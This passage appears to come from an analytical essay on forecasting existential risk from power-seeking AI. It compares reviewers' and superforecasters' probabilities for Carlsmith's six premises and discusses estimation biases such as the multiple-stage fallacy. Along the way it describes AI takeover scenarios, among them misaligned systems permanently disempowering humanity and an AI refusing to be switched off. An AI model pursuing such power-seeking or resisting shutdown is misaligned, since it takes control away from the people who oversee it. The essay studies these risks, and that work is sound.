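| Tarsney | 22% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 3.6% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 8% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
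| Anonymous 1 | 36% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 6.3% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 0.015% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

Three reviewers are missing from this comparison. Soares used three premises instead of six. David Wallace gave 95% for the damage premise and 75% for the disempowerment premise, but no number for premise 6. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, skipped premise 3 and put damage above 80% and disempowerment far below 1%. This reviewer may have misread the final premise.

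Thorstad's total is tiny because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%. He was as sure as anyone that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, though his later work lists several ways to deny it.

Excluding Thorstad, the highest figure is about 14 times the lowest for premises 1 to 3 and about 13 times the lowest for premises 4 to 6. The reviewers therefore disagreed about as much over what misaligned AI would do as over whether anyone would build it. Most of those who doubted the early premises also doubted the later ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland come first and second in both columns, while Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad are near the bottom of both. This could be because one belief, such as how careful companies will be, affects several premises, or because general optimism or pessimism affects every answer, but nine people are too few to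 tell.

Anonymous 1 is the clear exception, with the third-highest figure for the first three premises and the second-lowest for the last three.

### Two ways to reach 6%

Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 gave almost the same end-of-chain probability, 6.5% and 6.3%, but their separate answers to the last three premises describe very different futures. If the form had combined those premises into one, both might have written 6%, which would have hidden their disagreement. All the figures below assume that premises 1 to 3 are true.

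| | Aschenbrenner | Anonymous 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% |
| It does, and permanently disempowers humanity | 13% | 9% |
| It does both, and this is an existential catastrophe | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| It does the damage, but no permanent disempowerment follows | 52% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage is more likely than not. He points out that a committed terrorist group could already do a great deal of harm without powerful AI. But he expects people to stop the AI afterwards. Anonymous 1 also trusts people to correct AI's mistakes, but expects them to learn enough from smaller warnings to prevent the disaster. If it happened anyway, Anonymous 1 would expect humanity to lose.

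If such a disaster happened, Aschenbrenner's estimates would imply a 20% × 50% = 10% chance of existential catastrophe, up from 6.5%. Anonymous 1's would imply a 90% × 70% = 63% chance, ten times the original figure. Aschenbrenner could reasonably call for a calm investigation, while Anonymous 1 would have reason to treat the disaster as an emergency. Someone who knew only that both had started at about 6% could not predict this difference.

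Aschenbrenner's and Anonymous 1's stated totals differ, at 0.5% and 2%, because of an earlier step in the chain. Aschenbrenner gave a 25% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and Anonymous 1 gave 90%.

The superforecasters' first round contains a similar pair. One forecaster answered 30%, 70% and 98% for the last three premises, which multiply to 21%. Another answered 100%, 20% and 99%, which multiply to 20%. The first forecaster's answers imply only a 9% chance of damage without permanent disempowerment. The second was certain of the damage but gave an 80% chance that permanent disempowerment wouldn't follow.

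### Where the wording got in the way

Some differences between rows come from how people read the premises. Aschenbrenner says his 20% for premise 5 mostly counts catastrophic disempowerment and leaves out milder kinds. He adds that he would have given premise 6 less than 50% if he had counted the milder kinds.

He has two reasons for the 50%. He thinks people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so an AI that does take over is more likely to be only slightly misaligned. For example, it might understand what GDP is for and try to maximise it, but neglect opera. He also thinks AI might have better values than humans anyway. Carlsmith disagrees with both reasons. He thinks that where the first five premises hold, people mostly wanted to stop the AI and couldn't. He also thinks that goals unrelated to anything people care about are enough to produce a bad future,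 even if they aren't evil.

If Aschenbrenner has already left most of the mild cases out of premise 5, his first reason shouldn't also lower premise 6. But he suggests halving the probability for the second reason alone, which would account for the whole 50%, so he may not have counted anything twice. It's hard to be sure from the numbers, and his 10% for the two premises together is probably more reliable than either part.

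Garfinkel had a related difficulty with what counts as disempowerment. He imagines an AI that behaves like a benign dictator, caring about human welfare but refusing to let anyone switch it off. Carlsmith replies that this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if people can still direct a lot of resources as they like. Suppose a forecaster gives ruinous AI rule a 30% chance and the benign dictator a 10% chance. If both count as disempowerment, premise 5 gets 40% and premise 6 gets 75%. If only ruinous rule counts, they get 30% and 100%. The product is 30% either way, but a forecaster who mixed the two readings, combining 40% for premise 5 with 100% for premise 6, would get 40%.

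Garfinkel also wasn't sure whether to picture humanity losing its power in one disaster or a little each year, as different AI systems take different pieces of it. Carlsmith puts most weight on two possibilities. In one, a particular group of AI systems gets nearly all the power through a decisive advantage. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways within a fairly short period, perhaps under five years. He is more hopeful about slower versions, because people would have time to notice and coordinate.

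Garfinkel also had trouble with premise 4, because a trillion dollars of damage could come from a pandemic, a financial crash, the collapse of a very valuable company, or a policy that quietly slows economic growth, and some of these are far more alarming than others as steps towards AI rule. He found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately and would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate disempowerment directly. His answers of 50% and 30% imply 15% for the two together. His difficulty is a good argument for combining the two premises, at least for anyone who can't say what sort of disaster they have in mind. One commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* went further and merged the last three premises, following Soares. The commenter wrote that none of the three seemed silly, but that splitting them up didn't help.

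Garfinkel disagrees with Carlsmith mainly over premise 3, which Garfinkel put at 15% and Carlsmith at 40%. Using Carlsmith's figure would raise Garfinkel's total from 0.4% to 1.1%. Garfinkel's reasoning is that only some failures are natural for a technology. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers produces trousers that explode. He considers it an open question where AI that kills everyone falls between these two cases.

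### Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

The superforecasters' final medians multiply to about 0.2%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%. Yet they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to all three early premises, which include the claims that advanced AI will arrive and that it will be hard to align.

| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' running product | Carlsmith's running product |
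| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems become possible | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% | 72% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 58% | 40% | 41.8% | 20.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

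After three premises, the product of the superforecasters' probabilities is twice Carlsmith's. After four, the two products are close, at roughly 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. With the fifth premise, the superforecasters' figure drops to a twentieth of what it was, while Carlsmith's falls by a little more than half.

Replacing the superforecasters' answers on the late premises with Carlsmith's, one at a time, shows how much each premise matters. His 65% for damage would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, and so would his 95% for catastrophe. His 40% for disempowerment would raise it to 1.7%. Using all three would raise it to about 10%, twice his own total.

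So the two sides mostly disagree about whether AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to take power permanently. The superforecasters give a 9.9% chance to a disaster of that size that doesn't permanently disempower humanity, and Carlsmith gives a similar 8.1%. If premises 4 to 6 had been a single premise, the superforecasters' answers would imply a probability of 0.5% for it, against Carlsmith's 24.7%, and the superforecasters would seem to dismiss the danger of misaligned AI altogether.

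The 5% for premise 5 could mean that people would nearly always win, or that they would often lose and then recover. The medians don't show which.

Carlsmith moved a little towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust raw forecasts over such a long period, where the forecasters' record is less proven. He also regards premise 6 as largely a philosophical question, which is a reasonable reason not to defer to them on it. But the biggest disagreement is over premise 5, which is mostly a factual question about a contest between people and machines.

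The superforecasters also disagreed widely with one another, so a median such as 5% fairly summarizes the middle of the group but is hardly a consensus. In the first round, their answers ranged from 0.001% to 100% for premise 4 and from zero to 70% for premise 5.

### Totals that don't match the products

The last question on the form asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises are true. If a reviewer's beliefs are consistent, this probability must equal the product of their six earlier answers. The two figures roughly match for eight of the nine reviewers in the table. For example, Lifland's answers multiply to 30.0% and he stated 30%, while Levinstein's multiply to 11.4% and he stated 12%.

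This agreement may show only that the reviewers multiplied their answers together. Garfinkel wrote only that his answers "imply a probability of .4%", so his total was their product, not a separate estimate. He later said he was surprised by how small the result was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Lifland also wrote out the multiplication instead of giving a separate judgment.

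Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception. His six answers multiply to about 44%, but he stated an overall probability of 65%. Raising his last three answers couldn't close that gap, because his first three multiply to 52%, and the total can't exceed that even if damage, disempowerment and catastrophe are all certain. Either he also thought his early answers were too low, or the 65% includes futures that don't satisfy every premise. He has said that his real view is somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his answers, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy.

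The superforecasters' median total was also higher than their medians for the individual premises imply, at 1%, about five times the implied 0.2%. Premise 6 can't explain this gap either, because the product of the first five medians is only 0.5%. To reach 1% by changing premise 5 alone, they would have needed to answer 24% instead of 5%.

Their first round had the opposite gap.

| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
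| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises 1, 2 and 3 | 67.5%, 85%, 50% | 80%, 90%, 58% |
| Premises 4, 5 and 6 | 30%, 13.5%, 76.5% | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| Product of the medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median stated total | 0.3% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the product of the premise probabilities fell by about three quarters, which would suggest that the group had become less worried, but the stated total more than tripled. Some of this difference may come from new people joining. Medians also don't have to multiply together as one person's answers do, since the middle answer to each question can belong to a different forecaster.

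Individual answers avoid that complication. In the first round, about a dozen of the 21 superforecasters gave totals close to the product of their own answers for the premises. One gave a total of 12% when the product was 16%. Two others gave totals far above their products, one stating 5% when the product was 0.007% and the other 15% when it was 0.4%. Both totals match the forecaster's answer for premise 5, so these two may not have been assuming that the earlier premises were true when they answered that one.

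Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters directly whether, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Their median probability was 6%. They gave a 40% chance of such AI by 2070, so the two answers together imply at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by 2200, more than ten times the 0.2% from the six premises. This comparison is an imperfect test of the chain, because the direct question allows another 130 years and doesn't require a trillion dollars of damage. It is also about artificial general intelligence rather than APS systems, which the superforecasters thought were twice as likely to exist by 2070.

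## Whether dividing the argument distorts the estimate

The superforecasters' direct estimate was much higher than the product of the probabilities they gave the six premises. Dividing an argument can make people's estimates too low, and asking for a single estimate can make them too high, so either effect could explain the gap.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Silver listed six things Trump had to do and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had done the first four, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of doing the other two, while Silver's numbers implied 25%.

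In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this forecast to show how people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing the stages that lead to it, giving each a probability, and multiplying. He blames three mistakes. People estimate the later stages from the world as it looks now, when they should suppose that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also avoid very high probabilities, so every stage they add lowers the final probability, even if that stage is almost certain.

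People who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to the last mistake. To get 74% from two stages, Silver would have needed probabilities of about 90% and 80%. Yudkowsky thinks these would have sounded reckless without a market to support them.

One nomination is weak evidence against a method. Silver's figures implied that Trump had about a 6% chance of passing the first four stages, and events that unlikely do happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Silver's last two 50% estimates described Trump as he stood in August 2015, rather than a candidate who had already won most of the contest.

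Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had already estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. For instance, he had thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen brain would cost too much, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He left out other routes because he thought they barely mattered, and put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body below 0.1%.

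Kaufman conceded that it's hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully account for them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this could affect Kaufman's estimate. Kaufman gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone had developed a way to revive people.

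Kaufman defends the method by pointing out that businesses multiply the success rates of separate steps to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can check each step against data from thousands of visitors, and there is no comparable data on attempts at AI takeover. The example therefore supports the arithmetic more than it supports anyone's guesses about AI.

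Carlsmith lists much the same dangers, but adds that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast, can hide how many things have to go a certain way. Some events really do require many things to happen, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Besides his three-premise version, he suggests splitting the argument into many more premises to expose any requirements hidden inside his six premises, but he doesn't try it.

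### Two equally likely worlds

The first of Yudkowsky's mistakes can be large even with only two premises. Here, the premises are that misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage, and that this damage grows into permanent disempowerment. We consider it equally likely that we live in a careful world or a careless one.

| | Careful world | Careless world | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
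| AI does over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| If so, it permanently disempowers humanity | 10% | 95% | 52.5% |
| Both | 3% | 85.5% | 44% |

The true probability of both is 44%. Multiplying the two averages, 60% and 52.5%, gives only 31.5%.

The 52.5% is wrong because it gives the careful and careless worlds equal weight, even though the damage is more likely in the careless one. Out of 1,000 futures, 500 are careful and 500 are careless. The damage happens in 150 of the careful futures and 450 of the careless ones, so if it happens, there is a 75% chance that we live in the careless world. The second premise should therefore get 25% × 10% + 75% × 95%, or about 74%. Multiplying this by the 60% chance of the damage gives the right answer, about 44%.

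An estimator who knows all this can still adjust too little. Someone who raised the chance of the careless world only halfway, from 50% to 62.5%, would give the second premise 63% and end up with 38%.

Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the probability. Perhaps the worlds differ in how patient the AI systems are. Rash systems do the damage 90% of the time, but people then contain them 90% of the time. Patient systems do the damage only 30% of the time, but then win 95% of the time. The averages are the same as before, so their product is still 31.5%, but the true probability is now about 19%.

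This mistake therefore makes an estimate too low when the things that make one premise likely also make the next one likely. For AI, they probably do on the whole, because careless developers and fast progress would both make a disaster more likely and harder to contain. But the case of the patient systems is realistic enough that using a chain of premises is not by itself a reason to raise the total.

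### Answers that drift towards 50%

Psychologists have a simple model of why people avoid extreme probabilities. In the version that *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* builds on, a person imagines a limited number of cases, counts how many turn out a certain way, and blends the count with a prior expectation that favours neither side. With 18 imagined cases and a flat prior, the formula moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 50%, so an estimate that would have been 95% without the prior becomes 90.5%.

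If six premises each deserve a probability of 95%, their product is 74%. Drift toward 50% lowers that product to 55%, which is the effect Yudkowsky describes. But the same drift raises probabilities that are below 50%. If six premises each deserve 20%, the estimates would rise to 23%, and their product would more than double.

Correcting for a drift of this size would barely change Carlsmith's estimate. His 95% would become 100%, his 80% would become 83%, both his 65%s would become 67% and both his 40%s would become 39%, which would raise his total from 5.1% to 5.6%. The superforecasters' median for permanent disempowerment was 5%, so the same correction would reduce both that premise and their total to zero.

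The drift matters more for someone with Soares's beliefs. His six answers multiply to 69%, and a more timid person with the same beliefs would have reported 52%. That 17-point distortion is small compared with the gap between Soares's estimate and Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement has to be about AI unless the drift is far stronger than this.

### What experiments on judgment predict

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel tested how people judge events that require several things to happen. People chose between a gamble on a single event and one on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman describe the gambles in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, their 1974 survey of mistakes in judgment.

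| Gamble | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, putting the marble back each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the second gamble to the first, and the first to the third, though both choices lowered their chance of winning. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it far enough.

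This predicts errors in both directions when a single premise covers the whole takeover. Takeover requires AI systems to seek power, overpower humanity and stay in control, so a single guess at its probability should be too high, and dividing the premise would correct the guess. But AI might also get many chances to take over, through different developers and methods. People underestimate how likely at least one of many chances is to succeed, which would make the same guess too low.

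It is hard to infer from these gambles how large either error would be for AI. Choosing a 48% gamble over a 50% one shows that people ranked the two wrongly, but not how badly they misjudged the probabilities. The draws were also independent and the proportions known. Bar-Hillel's result supports using a calculator to multiply probabilities more strongly than it supports the view that folded estimates of AI risk are too high.

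Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, studied dividing an event into the different forms it could take, which people often confuse with dividing it into stages. They found that people give an event a higher probability when its description lists those forms, and a lower one when the description lists what could happen instead. In one test, people took the last digit of their phone number and estimated what percentage of couples had that many children. The average answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Because the digit came from their phone number, people had no reason to treat the question as a hint about the answer.

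In a follow-up, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (1997), Koehler, Brenner and Tversky told 115 Stanford students and staff about imaginary students, each studying economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course that each had taken. Participants judged separately how likely each student was to be studying each subject. The four answers should add up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 people had totals of 100% or less.

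According to the theory, people compare the evidence for economics with the evidence for "not economics", without thinking through everything that "not economics" includes. If the evidence supports all four subjects equally, but people give "not economics" only half the weight of the other three combined, economics gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%. Each of the other subjects also gets 40% when judged this way, so the total is 160%.

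The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science, such as statistics, than when it was modern physics. Evidence that fits every possibility can raise the estimate for each one. Similarly, news of an AI system breaking into a bank might make takeover through hacking, theft and blackmail all seem more likely.

These results have little bearing on Carlsmith's premises, which are stages. They matter more for chains of escape routes like those of Cappelen and colleagues or Bentham's Bulldog. Spelling out four or five ways to survive probably makes survival seem likelier, as spelling out eleven ways for AI to gain power probably does for defeat. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this effect. Koehler and colleagues cite studies that found it in doctors and options traders. *Medicine in words and numbers*, which used three medical cases, found that the probabilities given for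 the possible diagnoses added up to more than 100% even when the list was short, and that the excess was greater with a longer list.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the corresponding trick for making an event look likely. The arguer lists many routes to the event, any one of which would be enough, instead of many stages that all have to happen. If ten independent routes should each be given a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. Someone reluctant to give any route less than 7% would get 52%.

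Kaufman's own first cryonics estimate had a version of this problem. It included so many entries for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure. Six such entries at about 20% each would be enough to produce that figure.

### Mixing different people's answers

In 2022 a health economist made a more radical criticism in an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The economist argued that people overestimate AI risk because they multiply single numbers and ignore how uncertain those numbers are.

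The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that advanced AI would be invented. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The economist then had a computer repeat the following 5,000 times: pick one answer to each question at random, often from different people, and multiply the answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The essay summarised the 5,000 products as a risk of 1.6%.

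The products cluster at the low end because one low answer shrinks a product by more than a high answer can make up for. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% reduces that to 1.3%, while even 100% would leave it at 13%. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Commenters objected to the essay's use of the geometric mean of the odds to average the products, because it gives a lot of weight to very small probabilities. One commenter's example shows why that's a bad guide to betting. Suppose you win $80 if two coins both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%, and the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives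 about 9%, and at that probability you would turn the bet down.

The other main objection was to mixing different people's answers. People who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others, and picking answers at random removes that correlation. In an extreme case, one person answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives about 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each answer at random from one of the two people gives an average of only 2.6%. This is the same mistake as in the two-worlds example, since a single belief about the world may underlie all of a person's answers.

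The economist's replies to comments include enough figures to separate the two objections.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Mixing lowered the result by a third to a half, while the choice of average changed it by a factor of six or more. The 1.6% therefore results mostly from the choice of average. It also depends heavily on a few very low answers, and rose to about 7% when the economist dropped the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question.

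The survey is also relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint. Respondents gave an overall estimate as well, and it roughly matched the product of their separate answers, so dividing the argument doesn't seem to have lowered their totals much. But some of them may have reached the overall estimate by multiplying those answers.

The essay was right that the spread matters for decisions. A family told that its house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year might buy expensive insurance. But if houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance and all others have 1%, the family should find out who wired its house. For AI, the survey suggests looking into whether people could contain a misbehaving system. The 14 respondents who called themselves at least marginally expert differed from the rest mainly on this question. They put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at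 about one in two.

### A chain built around success

Lifland, who gave one of the highest overall probabilities of catastrophe among Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks that asking how catastrophe might happen leads people to underestimate its probability. He prefers to ask how we could reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, much as players of strategy board games aim for a position from which they would be confident of winning. For AI, an intermediate position might be one where the leading developers have agreed to slow down, and weaker AI systems watch for dangerous ones and help with alignment research.

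His main reason is the number of people who could build dangerous AI. The premises lead a reader to picture one system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But safety requires that nobody deploys such a system, including developers who haven't started yet. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of causing disaster, the chance that at least one does is 64%, but a reader who pictures a typical developer may answer 5%.

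Carlsmith agrees that the report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thinks a chain of premises about success in general would be too broad, because it would also have to cover the misuse of safe AI, disappointing futures with no obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepts that some of these are outside the report's scope, but still wants to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

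Someone with consistent beliefs gets the same answer about the same event from either approach. For everyone else, the drift towards 50% raises the estimated risk in a chain about success instead of lowering it. Suppose safety requires six things, each with an unbiased probability of 95%. The chance of safety is then 74%, and the risk is 26%. If each answer drifts to 90.5%, the chance of safety falls to 55% and the risk rises to 45%. A higher risk from a chain about success is therefore not evidence that the original chain was biased, because the new one may be biased the other way.

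Lifland's point about the number of developers doesn't depend on this, and an estimator can use it without restructuring the argument. When a premise says that *some* systems will do something, its probability depends on the worst of those systems.

### Routes the chain leaves out

Carlsmith's estimate counts only catastrophes in which every premise is true, so it leaves out AI that gives power to the wrong people and misaligned AI that causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Lifland's answers for the six premises gave 30%, but he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at about 35% to 40%.

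The product is therefore a lower bound on the estimator's own overall estimate, but the real risk could be smaller if the estimator was too pessimistic about one of the premises. A chain about success gives a lower bound on the estimated chance of safety, and so an upper bound on the estimated risk, since people might also be safe for reasons that aren't on its list. An estimator whose catastrophe chain gives 12% and whose success chain gives 60% should put the overall risk between 12% and 40%.

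Jan Kulveit and colleagues described one of the missing routes in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Companies need workers and customers, and ideas spread when people choose to repeat them. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence over large institutions, even where they have no vote.

As AI takes over people's work, their hold over governments and companies weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Any company or country that insists on keeping people in charge may fall behind those that don't. Losing influence in one area also makes the losses in others worse, because owners who no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

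All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, without the systems planning together or seizing anything. In Carlsmith's chain, premise 4 would then be false, because there would be no large-scale misaligned power-seeking, and premise 3 might be false too.

Slow change gives people time to notice and object, but they would be losing their means of objecting at the same time. A strike, for example, achieves nothing when nobody needs the strikers' labor. Whether voters would act early enough is a political question that evidence about the goals of AI systems doesn't answer.

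To avoid counting any future twice, the estimator should ask how likely gradual disempowerment is in the futures where the chain *doesn't* end in catastrophe. If the answer is 4%, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 5.1% + 94.9% × 4%, or 8.9%. With a total as high as 77%, simply adding a 40% chance of gradual disempowerment would give an impossible 117%, while applying the 40% to the remaining 23% gives 86%.

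### Checking an estimate both ways

Most of these errors are easier to find with two estimates than with one. An estimator can first write down a direct estimate of the chance that AI leaves humanity permanently disempowered, then estimate the probability of each step in the chain. If they start with the steps, they may just multiply those probabilities and report the product as their direct estimate.

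Suppose someone directly estimates a 30% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity. They also estimate the probability of three premises: some systems seek enough power to disempower humanity (80%), those systems overpower humanity (40%), and the loss is permanent (50%). Multiplying these gives 16%, so the estimator looks for the reasons the two results differ.

The direct estimate includes 5 percentage points for gradual disempowerment, which the chain doesn't cover. Removing them leaves 25%. The estimator then reconsiders each premise, assuming the earlier ones have come true. An AI that had beaten every army on Earth could probably also run its own factories, so the probability of permanence should be 70% instead of 50%.

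| | From the chain | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 16% | 30% |
| Without gradual disempowerment | 16% | 25% |
| After raising permanence to 70% | 22% | 25% |
| With gradual disempowerment added back | 27% | 30% |

The remaining 3-point gap isn't worth trying to close. Changing the premises until the two estimates matched exactly would make it pointless to have two. If the gap had stayed at 14 points, the honest choice would have been to report both.

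It's safer to apply a doubt about the whole argument once, at the end, than to each premise. Carlsmith has two such doubts. The whole argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he mostly discusses it with friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. He tried to allow for such doubts in his probabilities, but found it difficult. If a doubt of this kind were strong enough to halve his estimate, the total would fall from 5.1% to about 2.6%. Halving the probability of each of the six premises instead would bring it below 0.1%.
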